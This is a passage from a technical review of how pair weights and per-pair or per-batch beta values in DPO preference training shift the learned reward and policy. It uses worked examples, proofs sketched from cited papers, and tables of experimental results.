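Liu and Yan varied the ratio of the two weights directly. They kept a weight of 1 on pairs where the winner had the better score and varied the average weight on conflict pairs from 1 to 0. For each setting, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then measured the average length, or the chance of a wrong answer, over the two responses in each training pair, counting each response in proportion to its relative probability under the policy. In HelpSteer2, where the score favours short answers, the longer response wins 57% of the pairs. In the pairs built from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the more detailed explanation wins, and it has the wrong answer in 71%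 of the pairs.

| Average weight on conflict pairs | Expected length, HelpSteer2 (characters) | Expected chance of a wrong answer, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,227 | 36.3% |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1,247 | 42.2% |
| 0.7 | 1,223 | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 39.2% |
| 0.3 | 1,197 | 37.9% |
| 0 (conflict pairs removed) | 1,182 | 22.5% |

The weights changed what the models preferred, and in both datasets they eventually reversed the preference. The formula for u* also suggests where the reversal should occur. If a policy can tell the GSM8K responses apart only by whether they are correct, it should reverse at a weight of 0.41. Correct answers win 29% of the time, so a weight of 0.41 on the other 71% makes the two groups even, and any lower weight makes the policy favour correct answers. Liu and Yan derive almost the same number, 0.40, by comparing how strongly the two groups of pairs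 push the expected cost up or down at the first training step. The measured reversal came at about 0.27. On HelpSteer2 they predicted 0.71 and measured about 0.76. Close agreement would be surprising, because a real model distinguishes responses by much more than one score.

When the conflict pairs were removed altogether, the policy also learned much less from the preferences. On four datasets, its relative probability of the preferred response rose only 7% to 41% as much as with ordinary DPO. On a fifth, a summarization dataset, that probability fell below the starting model's. One would expect this if the remaining verdicts mostly repeat the score.

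### When no reward fits

Rewards have to add up. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, then A's exceeds C's by 2. A shift that comes from a reward must do the same, so for any three responses to a prompt,

shift(A, B) + shift(B, C) = shift(A, C).

Many plausible weights fail this test. Suppose a developer gives a comparison a weight of 2 when a judge agrees with the recorded verdict and 1 when it disagrees, and the judge ranks A above B above C. The shift is then log 2, or 0.69, in favour of the judge's choice on each of the three pairs. The shifts for A over B and B over C add up to log 4, but the shift for A over C is only log 2, so no set of scores for A, B and C can produce all three.

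An extremely flexible policy would not help, because its implicit reward assigns one number to each response, so the margin between A and C must equal the A–B margin plus the B–C margin. Qu and colleagues' proof assumes that each pair's margin can move independently, which is impossible when pairs share a response. Training therefore reaches a compromise. If annotators are indifferent among A, B and C and the three pairs are equally common, the formula for u* gives a preference of 66.7% on every pair. Minimizing the total loss instead gives 61.5% on A–B and B–C and 71.8% on A–C. The reward therefore depends on how often the dataset includes each comparison.

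Weighting by the judge's probability passes the test, and weighting by its agreement alone fails, but a small change can make the probability fail too. Suppose the judge scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the developer sets a floor of 0.2 under the weights so that every record keeps some influence. The shifts on A–B and B–C are still 1 each. On A–C, the floor raises the smaller weight from 0.12 to 0.2 while the larger stays at 0.88, so the shift is 1.48 instead of 2, the sum of the other two shifts.

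Liu and Yan's method has a similar problem. They use the weight of Meng and colleagues but raise gap/τ to the eighth power, so a conflict pair has weight exp(−(gap/τ)^8). This weight acts almost like a cutoff, leaving mild conflicts nearly untouched and removing severe ones. For three responses whose scores are τ apart, the shifts are 1, 1 and 2^8 = 256. When the score is length, the shifts therefore do not correspond to any reward, because the largest would have to equal the sum of the other two. When the score is correctness, they do, because correctness has only two values. At least two of any three responses then have the same score, so there is no shift between them and their shifts against the third are equal.

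If a prompt has only two responses in the data, they form a single pair, so there is nothing to add up and any shift is possible. The inconsistency can still appear across prompts, because the model applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

### The conditions behind the formula

**Both verdicts must occur.** Most datasets record one verdict per pair, so the observed rate on each pair is 0 or 1. If a model can memorize the dataset, the optimal margin is then infinite, whatever the weight. *Margin Adaptive DPO* describes the same problem for ordinary DPO when all the sampled annotators agree. In practice, training stops early, and the model combines what it learns from similar pairs with opposite verdicts. The shift therefore matters most for general features, such as length, that many pairs share.

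Some methods, by design, give the opposite verdict no weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small judge on some human labels and use it to label the remaining pairs. They weight each pair by 2(σ(m) − 0.5), where m is the judge's score for the winner minus its score for the loser. The judge gives each pair only one label, so w− is zero and the loss pushes every pair's margin upward without limit. The weight affects only how fast the margin grows. With human labels for only 30% of the data, their method outperformed DPO trained entirely on human labels. The formula for u* cannot explain this gain, which must come from how the model generalizes and where training stops.

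**The weights must be positive.** With human labels, Afzali and colleagues' formula can produce negative weights, which leave the loss without a minimum. If the judge gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, the weight is 0.6 when that response wins and −0.6 when it loses. With q = 0.6, the average loss then keeps falling by about 0.24 for each unit that the margin grows. Giving zero weight to only one of the two verdicts is milder, but it also removes the minimum because all the remaining verdicts favor the same response.

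The formula gives a fixed target only if the weights stay fixed during training. If they depend on the model being trained, the ratio w+/w− can change with the margin, and the target then changes too.

**The policy must be able to fit every pair.** Otherwise it has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and then even weights that don't depend on the labels can affect the result.

**The data must connect the responses.** Comparisons determine a response's reward only relative to other responses that a chain of comparisons links to it. The policy formula covers every response, including those no judge saw, and for these the model extrapolates. Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote answers far outside the range of lengths in their data, so a shift that looks modest on the training pairs may have larger effects on new text.

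**The loss must be logistic.** Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the log-ratio margin u/β and a target of 1/(2β). The margin that minimizes this loss is (2q′ − 1)/(2β), where q′ is the preference rate after resampling by weight. In the example with q = 0.6 and weights of 1 and 2, q′ is 43%, so the preference flips under IPO too. But the optimal margin is no longer the sum of a term for q and a term for the weights, so a product weight does not simply add a reward.

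### The label-swap test

Recomputing a weight with the verdict swapped shows whether the weight depends on the label and, if it does, how much it shifts the policy. The log of the ratio of the two weights, w+/w−, is how much the weight adds to the margin, and dividing it by β gives the effect on the policy's log-odds. Developers can measure this shift before training with only the code that computes the weights and a way to order the two responses that ignores the verdict. Luo and colleagues suggest ordering them by a hash of their text.

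If a pair's weight is 5 plus the winner's grade minus the loser's, with grades from 1 to 5, then a pair graded 4 and 3 has a weight of 6 when the higher-graded response wins and 4 when it loses. The log of the ratio of these weights is 0.41. Grades of 3 and 2 give the same result. Grades of 4 and 2 give weights of 7 and 3 and a log-ratio of 0.85, close to the 0.81 from adding the two one-grade steps. In the middle of the scale, this weight therefore acts much like a reward of 0.41 per grade, which at β = 0.1 makes a response about 58 times more likely for each grade. The match is worse at the extremes, where grades of 5 and 1 give a log-ratio of 2.20 but four one-grade steps add up to 1.62.

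When the shifts add up, they give each response a score, and plotting the scores against length or other features shows which features the weight rewards. For prompts with three or more responses, the gap between the two sides of the addition rule measures how far the weight's effect is from that of any reward.

Two kinds of weight need extra care. The first is an annotator's stated strength of preference, which code cannot recompute for a verdict the annotator did not give. The developer needs several judgments per pair and has to compare the average strength on each side. The second is a weight from a judge trained on the same records it weights. If the weight is the absolute value of the judge's margin, it passes the test, because swapping the labels with the judge held fixed does not change it. The weight still depends on the label if the judge has partly memorized its training data,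 because the margin will be larger when the recorded verdict fits the judge's general pattern than when it goes against that pattern. Training the judge on one half of the data and weighting the other half avoids this.

A developer who wants to emphasize some pairs without changing the reward can use the average of w+ and w− for both verdicts. If the developer wants to shift the reward, adding the shift to it directly, as Park and colleagues do with length, gives others a coefficient they can see and tune.

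## Do weights that ignore the verdict change anything?

A label-independent weight leaves the optimal margin of each separate pair unchanged, because the log of w+/w− is zero. It also has no effect on the final policy if some policy can match every preference rate in the data. If none can, training has to leave errors on some pairs, and the weights determine which pairs those are.

Take a policy that can express only one general taste for long answers, so that it has the same margin u whenever a long answer competes with a short one. Suppose 80% of judges prefer the long answer on coding prompts and 40% do on factual questions, with equally many pairs of each. If coding pairs have weight w_1 and factual pairs w_2, the slope of the weighted loss is zero when

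σ(u) = (w_1 · 0.8 + w_2 · 0.4) / (w_1 + w_2).

With equal weights, the policy learns a 60% preference for long answers. A weight of 3 on the factual questions lowers this to 50%. A weight of 5 lowers it to 47%, so the policy now favors short answers even on coding prompts. The result is always a weighted average of the two rates, so label-independent weights can't take it below 40% or above 80%, but label-dependent weights can.

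### Projecting the true reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the compromise in general terms. The average DPO loss on a pair is the sum of two parts:

average loss = H(q) + d(q ‖ σ(u)).

H(q) is the entropy of the verdicts, which depends only on how evenly the judges split, so training cannot reduce it. The other part, d, is the KL divergence between the true preference rate and the rate that the policy's margin implies. If the data contain n comparisons of a pair and each has weight w, training minimizes

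Σ n · w · d(q ‖ σ(u)).

Gopalan and colleagues prove the version without w and describe DPO as a projection, which finds the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express. The comparison counts n define "closest", and a label-independent weight multiplies those counts. If the policy can express the true reward, every d can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the counts affect which reward DPO finds. Gopalan and colleagues argue that language models are normally misspecified because they have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses.

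The example has one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single parameter θ. The responses have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0. The policy's implicit rewards are therefore (a, −a, 0), where a = βθ, apart from a constant that cancels when rewards are compared. The true rewards are (1, 2, 0). Fitting only one comparison would require a = −0.5 for responses 1 and 2, a = 1 for 1 and 3, or a = −2 for 2 and 3.

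Suppose the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, and the comparison of responses 1 and 3 has weight w. The slope of the loss at a = 0 is

2 · (0.5 − 0.269) + w · (0.5 − 0.731) − (0.5 − 0.881) = 0.843 − 0.231w.

Each bracket is the policy's preference rate at a = 0 minus the true one. The factor 2 is there because the margin between responses 1 and 2 is 2a, and the last sign is negative because the margin between responses 2 and 3 is −a. Without weights the slope is positive, so the minimum lies at a negative a, and the policy correctly prefers response 2 to response 1. Once w exceeds 0.843/0.231, about 3.65, the slope is negative and the preference reverses. With β = 0.1, the trained policies are as follows:

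| Weight on 1 vs 3 | a | Probability of response 1 | Probability of response 2 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | under 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.97 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 13% | 59% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 73% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 98% | under 0.1% | 0.98 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 1.00, so weights of 5 and 10 make the model worse than it was before training. This happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. Gopalan and colleagues produce the same failure with very uneven comparison counts, while weighting causes it even on balanced data. The fit is poor even without weights, because *a* is negative, which ranks response 1 below response 3.

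A separate reward model in which each response has its own free parameter would recover the rewards (1, 2, 0) with any positive weights. Training the one-parameter policy against those rewards would move it towards response 2. When β is large, the best a is −0.5 regardless of the weights. Gopalan and colleagues note that two-stage training of this kind cannot lower the average reward if the reward model is accurate. A label-independent weight that is harmful in DPO can therefore be harmless in a reward model's loss.

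### Weights during training

Even when a policy can fit every pair, weights affect the order in which it learns them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient step raises a response's probability if its average true win rate against its opponents in the data is higher than the win rate the current policy implies. At the start of training, the implied rate is 50% for every response.

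Now suppose training can adjust the reward of each of the three responses independently. Response 1 beats response 3 in 73% of comparisons and response 2 in 27%. If both comparisons are equally common, its average win rate is 50%, so the first training step doesn't change its reward. Giving the comparison with response 3 a weight of 3 raises the average to 62%, and the first step increases response 1's reward. Giving that weight to the comparison with response 2 instead lowers the average to 38%, and the first step decreases the reward. All these runs reach the same rewards if training continues to convergence, but a run that stops early ends with different rewards.

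The result assumes that training on one response does not affect the others, but in a language model it does. When Kim and colleagues took a gradient step on a single preference pair, a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely.

### When people disagree

A more flexible policy removes the problem in the three-response example. It does not help when judges have different rewards, because an implicit reward assigns only one number to each response. Even if each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled preference rates generally fit no single set of rewards.

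Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that a fully flexible policy trained with DPO reaches the same optimum under every sampling distribution only if the pooled rates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose nearly all the sampled comparisons are between A and B. The optimal policy must then match the preference rate for that pair. If the optimum never depended on the sampling, the same policy would have to match the rate for every other pair too, which is possible only if the rates follow the Bradley-Terry model. More data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

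What does DPO learn in this case? Suppose the dataset draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, in which response j has share μ_j. At the optimum, every response i satisfies

Σ_j μ_j · (true rate at which i beats j) = Σ_j μ_j · σ(r_i − r_j),

where r is the implicit reward. The left side is the Borda count of response i, its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals they beat on each ballot. The right side rises with r_i, so the response with the higher Borda count also has the higher implicit reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapt this result from earlier work on reward models.

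A response's Borda count depends on how often it is compared with each of the others. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users assign three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half assign them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5 against 4.5 for the first. The first two are almost tied in direct comparisons, with the first winning 49.8% of the time. But the first beats the third in 57% of comparisons, and the second beats it in only 52%, so extra comparisons with the third response help the first. If the third response's share of the sampling rises from 0.02 to 0.04, with the other two kept equal, the first response overtakes the second in Borda count, at a share of about 0.037. Giving every comparison that involves the third response a weight of about 2, whichever response wins, has the same effect.

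The reversal is very small, changing the margin between the first two responses from about −0.004 to 0.0006, which would hardly be noticeable in the policy's output even at β = 0.1. If all three responses are sampled equally often, the margin is about 0.07, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives the first response about twice as often as the second. Maximizing the users' average reward under the same KL penalty would instead make the second about 148 times as likely as the first.

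Shirali and colleagues also looked for this sensitivity in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning, then computed Borda counts. When all four answers were equally common, the third had the highest Borda count, even though no group liked it best. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability was enough to change the Borda winner.

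Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions, and the winner in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. On a question with four answers, moving 23% is like raising one answer's share from 25% to 48%, or giving all its comparisons a weight of about 2.8. These counts are estimates because the respondents chose among answers instead of comparing them in pairs.

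*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best average utility a policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case over populations. For DPO under a limit on KL divergence, distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. If the two responses in a pair are drawn in a correlated way, distortion can be unbounded even when that sharpness is fixed. Pair weights can create such a correlation. Independent draws stay independent if the weight is the product of a separate factor for each response, but not if it depends on, say, the similarity of the two responses. These results are worst cases, and the examples behind them need not resemble real preference data.

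### The winners' and losers' distributions

Another description of the optimum seems to avoid the Bradley-Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, let π_w be the distribution of winning responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of losing ones. If winners and losers are drawn independently of each other, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

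π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

DPO therefore raises the probability of responses that are more common among winners than among losers.

The formula assumes that winners and losers are independent, which implies the Bradley-Terry model, although Pan and colleagues say the formula doesn't depend on it. Under independence, the odds that y_1 beats y_2 are π_w(y_1) · π_l(y_2) divided by π_w(y_2) · π_l(y_1), which is a Bradley-Terry model with reward log(π_w/π_l). In that setting, label-independent weights can't change a flexible policy's optimum. When people disagree, winners and losers are usually not independent, and the formula no longer gives the exact optimum.

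Their experiments, on a model with 8 billion parameters, suggest that the winners matter more than the losers. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded responses, they kept the worst response as the loser and improved the winner from "low" to "best". The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. Keeping the best response as the winner and worsening the loser from "high" to "worst" raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. These gains came from replacing responses, so they are larger than weighting could achieve, because weighting can emphasize good winners already in the data but can't add better ones.

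### Weights as voting power

In both the Borda count and the projection, a weight acts like a number of votes. If the policy has to compromise between prompts, doubling a prompt's weight doubles its influence on the compromise.

Weights on annotators act as votes even when the policy can fit every pair. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group that prefers the first response 90% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a group that prefers it 20% of the time. The pooled preference rate is 62%. Giving the smaller group a weight of 2 changes it to

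(0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 2 · 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.4 · 2) = 50%,

and a weight of 3 changes it to 43%, so the policy now favors the second response.

An annotator weight passes the label-swap test on each record, because it would be the same if the annotator had chosen the other response. Across all the votes on a pair, though, the average weight depends on the label. The smaller group casts most of the votes for the second response, so those votes have an average weight of 1.84, compared with 1.13 for votes for the first. A developer who weights annotators by experience or by agreement with colleagues may therefore be changing whose preferences prevail, even if they only meant to reduce noise.

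### Choosing the weights on purpose

**Protecting the worst-served group.** *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) replaces the average DPO loss with the highest loss of any group. A weighted average of the group losses is highest when all the weight is on the highest loss, so the method amounts to finding group weights during training. It also adds the group's identity to the prompt so the policy can answer each group differently. The weights then matter where a change to shared parameters helps one group and hurts another. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and made the groups' losses more equal.

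If the policy must use one margin for both groups in the annotator example, the worst group's loss is smallest at a margin of zero. This is the same 50% preference that a weight of 2 on the smaller group produces. But a group's loss can be high even when the policy matches its preferences exactly. Suppose the first group still prefers the first response 90% of the time while the second is evenly split. The second group's loss is lowest at 50%, where it is 0.693. A plain worst-group objective is therefore also smallest at 50%, and minimizing it overrides the first group's strong preference even though the second group has no preference.

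**Keeping only unanimous pairs.** Maximizing average reward gives every person equal influence. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons do not determine which response has the highest average reward, so no choice of weights can guarantee finding it. They propose collecting one verdict per pair from every type of user and training only on pairs where all types agree, giving the rest a weight of zero. When all k types agree, the log-odds that they prefer the first response equal the sum of their reward differences, which is k times the average difference. The method therefore also multiplies the margin by k inside the logistic function.

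The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To build the training set, they repeatedly sampled the three verdicts on each pair until all three agreed, which a real survey could rarely do. In the example where half the population assigns the first two responses rewards of 6 and 1 and the other half assigns them 3 and 9, fewer than 1% of comparisons between them would be unanimous. The researchers also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct form that recovers the average reward must discard every pair with disagreement.

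**Discounting duplicates.** Datasets often contain near-copies of answers because the models that write them repeat themselves. Each copy adds another opponent of the same kind, which changes the Borda counts. In the example where the third response has a sampling share of 0.02, adding one exact copy of it raises their combined share to 0.039 and changes which response ranks first.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard reward estimator has this weakness and correct it with weights that don't depend on the labels. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights.

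In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted estimator ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, and adding copies hardly changes that average.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies, the topic the standard estimator rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted estimator's rewards stayed almost the same. The researchers caution that nobody knows how common such copies are in real preference data.

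Their weights also determine how much each opponent counts. Equal areas of the space get equal influence, even if a model rarely writes the answers there. A developer who cares about comparisons between likely answers may prefer to give frequent answers more weight.

### How large is the effect?

Modern language models are plausibly flexible enough that label-independent weights have little effect on errors that come from a shortage of parameters. A large model can learn that people want long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, so it doesn't need one margin for both.

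Gopalan and colleagues report indirect evidence that the shortage still matters. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data, which lets the loss fit preference rates that the policy can't express. A penalty keeps these numbers from replacing changes that the policy should make. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 27.1% for ordinary DPO and 25.4% for the starting model. The added numbers may also help in other ways, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of misspecification alone.

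Flexibility does not reduce disagreement between people, but disagreement may seldom change a ranking. In the Pew data, about 80% of questions kept the same Borda order under every sampling distribution. Chen and colleagues built preference rates for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of graded answers. For their experiments, they kept 4,924 strongly transitive sets and 118 sets whose preferences formed a cycle. Strong transitivity means that for any three responses in order, the best beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. A better response therefore does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so changing how often each response is sampled cannot reverse their Borda order.

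The HelpSteer result is weaker than it appears because Chen and colleagues computed each preference rate from the difference between two grades on a randomly chosen quality, rather than from repeated human choices between the responses. Weights can also change the policy without changing the order of the responses, because they can alter the size of a margin. At β = 0.1, a change of 0.1 in the margin multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7.

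A direct test would train the same language model twice on the same human verdicts, changing only a label-independent weight, but none of these studies did this. A developer can get a first indication from an unweighted model by comparing its predicted preference rates with the observed rates on held-out pairs, separately for each group the weights would favor or discount. If the model predicts 60% for both coding and factual prompts while the true rates are 80% and 40%, weighting one group more will move the policy towards that group's rate. If the predictions are right within every group and subgroup, the same weights should have little effect on the final policy.

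## How do weights interact with the KL penalty?

When developers train a policy with reinforcement learning, the program computes the KL penalty directly. For each response that the policy writes, it subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as the standard approach. DPO has no separate KL term. The penalty enters only through β, which sits inside the logistic function, while a weight sits outside it:

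w · [−log σ(β · h)].

Here h is the log-ratio gap, the margin u divided by β. It measures how far training has moved the log-odds between the two responses from their value under the reference policy. Both a weight and β can make a pair count for more at the start of training, but they affect where training ends differently.

### The same first step, a different endpoint

Suppose the first response's reward exceeds the second's by 1, so it wins 73.1% of the time. Averaged over the verdicts, the slope of the loss with respect to h is

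w · β · (σ(βh) − 0.731).

At the start h is zero, so multiplying either w or β by 5 makes the first step five times as large. The slope reaches zero when βh = 1. A label-independent weight multiplies the whole slope and cannot move that point, but β can:

| Setting | Slope at the start | Log-ratio gap at the optimum | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, β = 0.1 | 0.023 | 10 | × 22,000 |
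| Weight 5, β = 0.1 | 0.116 | 10 | × 22,000 |
| Weight 1, β = 0.5 | 0.116 | 2 | × 7.4 |

The difference is largest for responses that the reference policy rarely writes. If the prompt has only these two responses and the reference policy writes the better one 1% of the time, a gap of 10 raises that probability to 99.6%, at a KL distance of 4.56. A gap of 2 raises it to only 6.9%, at a KL distance of 0.08.

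A weight changes how fast the policy approaches its optimum. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, a weight of 5 makes the policy cover any given fraction of the distance five times as fast. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes it 25 times as fast, because the steps start out five times as large and the distance is one fifth as long.

*SP^2DPO* proves that fixed weights cannot reproduce the effect of a β that varies between pairs. A loss with β = 0.1 has the same slope as one with β = 0.5 only if its weight falls as the gap grows, from 5 at a gap of zero to 1.0 at a gap of 5 and 0.12 at a gap of 10.

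If a weight depends on the label, it adds a hidden reward, which β also divides. The length penalty described earlier, a factor of 1,024 per doubling of length at β = 0.1, falls to a factor of four at β = 0.5. Raising β does not correct the bias, because it shrinks the effect of the annotators' reward by the same factor, so the weight supplies the same share of a margin at every β.

### A separate beta for each prompt or pair

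Some methods vary β within the dataset. If β depends only on the prompt, DPO still solves a KL-penalized objective, which is to maximize the average over prompts of

average reward − β(x) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

When β varies by prompt, the best policy for each prompt has β(x) in place of β, and Z(x) still cancels because both responses share it. A developer could use a β of 0.5 to keep the model close to the reference policy on medical questions and a β of 0.05 to let it move further away in fiction. Weights of 1 and 10 on the two kinds of prompt would not do this, since they leave every optimal gap unchanged.

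A β that varies between pairs generally does not correspond to any KL penalty. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the developer uses β = 0.1 for A–B and B–C but 0.2 for A–C. The target gap for each pair, which is its reward difference divided by β, is then 10. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 20, so no policy can match all three targets. Training therefore produces a compromise that depends on how often each comparison occurs and on its weight.

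The conflict cannot arise within a prompt that has only one pair, because a β for the pair is then also a β for the prompt. *SP^2DPO* removed duplicate prompts from UltraFeedback before training on 59,960 pairs, so its schedule avoids this problem. It has a different one. The method sets

β = 0.03 + 0.27 · magnitude · confidence,

where language models grade how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the recorded verdict is justified. That confidence could change if the other response had won, so β depends on the label. If annotators are evenly split and β is 0.2 when the first response wins but 0.1 when the second does, the loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 4.2. The policy's odds then favour the first response by an extra factor of 67, although the annotators have no preference. The label-swap test is therefore useful for β as well as for weights.

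*SP^2DPO* did not clearly outperform DPO with a single β. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, its default schedule, which combines three grading models with three prompts each, scored 0.06 to 0.63 points below DPO with a tuned β on all three models where the researchers tried it. The best of several schedules beat tuned DPO on two of four models, by 1.07 and 0.10 points, but the researchers picked that schedule by its score on the same test. A random β for each pair did worse than the default schedule on all three models, which suggests the grades carry some useful information.

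**Changing beta from batch to batch.** Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, started from the observation that the best β depends on the data. When the two responses in each pair were of similar quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a small model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When the losers came from a much weaker model, a higher β tended to help. Their method measures each pair's margin M during training and sets

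β = 0.1 · [1 + α · (average M in the batch − running average of M)].

It also leaves out about 20% of the pairs in each batch, mostly those with unusual margins. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data:

| Method | Win rate, 410 million parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
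| Leaving out pairs only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Changing β accounts for more of the gain in the larger model, and leaving out pairs accounts for more in the smaller one. The full method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 40.4 to 43.4.

Wu and colleagues also tried the rule on individual pairs, and it did worse. They mixed pairs whose losers came from the weaker model into the ordinary data:

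| Share of pairs with a much weaker loser | Fixed β | β per pair | β per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

They attribute the failure to outliers, which receive extreme values of β. With α = 0.6, β even becomes negative for a pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below the average, which reverses the pair's label. Averaging over a batch of 64 independent pairs cuts the spread in β to one eighth, so negative values become rare and training stays closer to a single KL-penalized objective.

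Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose a β for each pair. They estimate what the policy would look like under a slightly lower and a slightly higher β by extrapolating from the token scores of the current policy and the reference policy. If either change would separate the winner from the loser more clearly than the current β does, they use that value for the pair. The average of the chosen values becomes the starting β for the next batch.

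If the extrapolation were exact for whole responses, the rule would depend only on the sign of the margin. The log-ratio gap is inversely proportional to β, so lowering β enlarges a positive gap and makes a negative gap more negative. The rule would therefore lower β on pairs the policy already orders correctly and raise it on the others. This agrees with the researchers' measurements, in which the pairs with a raised β had smaller margins on average.

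Wu and colleagues' rule does the opposite and gives a higher β to pairs with larger margins. The rule fails on individual pairs, and Lee and colleagues suspect the reason is that confusing pairs then receive smaller gradients. Lee and colleagues' method scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3 for DPO and 43.4 for the batch-level method with the same Llama model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule, because the average β also drifts during their training and the scores for the other methods come from earlier papers.

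### Weights in a reward model

The loss for a separate reward model doesn't include β. The weights apply in this loss, and the KL penalty applies later, during reinforcement learning. If the reward model can fit every preference rate and both stages reach their optimum, the resulting policy is the same as with weighted DPO.

Because the two stages are separate, a developer can inspect the weighted reward before choosing β and can change β later without retraining the reward model. The program also measures KL on responses the policy has just generated, so the developer can see when the policy moves further from the reference model than intended.

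### An added supervised term

Some recipes add a supervised term to the DPO loss, which raises the probability of the winner directly:

weighted DPO loss + λ · [−log π(y_w|x)].

Without this term, multiplying every weight by 5 leaves the optimum unchanged. With it, the effect is the same as dividing λ by 5.

The pair from the earlier example has a reward gap of 1, and we assume the reference policy writes its two responses equally often. The supervised term alone would teach the policy to write each response as often as it wins, which is a log-ratio gap of 1. DPO alone would lead to a gap of 10 at β = 0.1. With λ = 0.1 and an average weight of 1, the combined loss is lowest at a gap of 2.3, where the policy still writes the less preferred response 9% of the time. With an average weight of 5, the gap rises to 7.4 and the share falls to 0.06%.

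Scaling the weights to average one keeps the overall balance between the preference and supervised terms, but the supervised term still has relatively less influence on heavily weighted pairs than on lightly weighted ones. Multiplying both terms by the weight keeps the balance the same on every pair, but it also makes the model imitate the preferred responses in heavily weighted pairs more.

### When each pair has only one verdict

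When a pair has only one verdict, the optimal margin is infinite, whatever the weight or the value of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that KL control fails when one response always wins, because the best policy then never produces the other, however large β is. The same can happen when people disagree but the sample is small. If the true preference rate is 80%, three judgments of the pair will all agree 52% of the time.

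They demonstrated the failure with three possible responses and one preference label for each pair. The first response was preferred to the other two, and the second to the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the first response at every β they tried. In a further test, it pushed the probability of a response that was never preferred towards zero, again at every β.

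How do weights affect a run that has no finite endpoint? One pair is enough to work this out. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, the margin rises at the rate

w · σ(−u) = w / (1 + e^u),

if t stands for β² times the learning rate times the number of steps. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^u and integrating from u = 0 gives

u + e^u = 1 + wt.

Dividing u by β gives the log-ratio gap. In the table, training time means the learning rate times the number of steps:

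| Training time | Gap with weight 1, β = 0.1 | Gap with weight 5, β = 0.1 | Gap with weight 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
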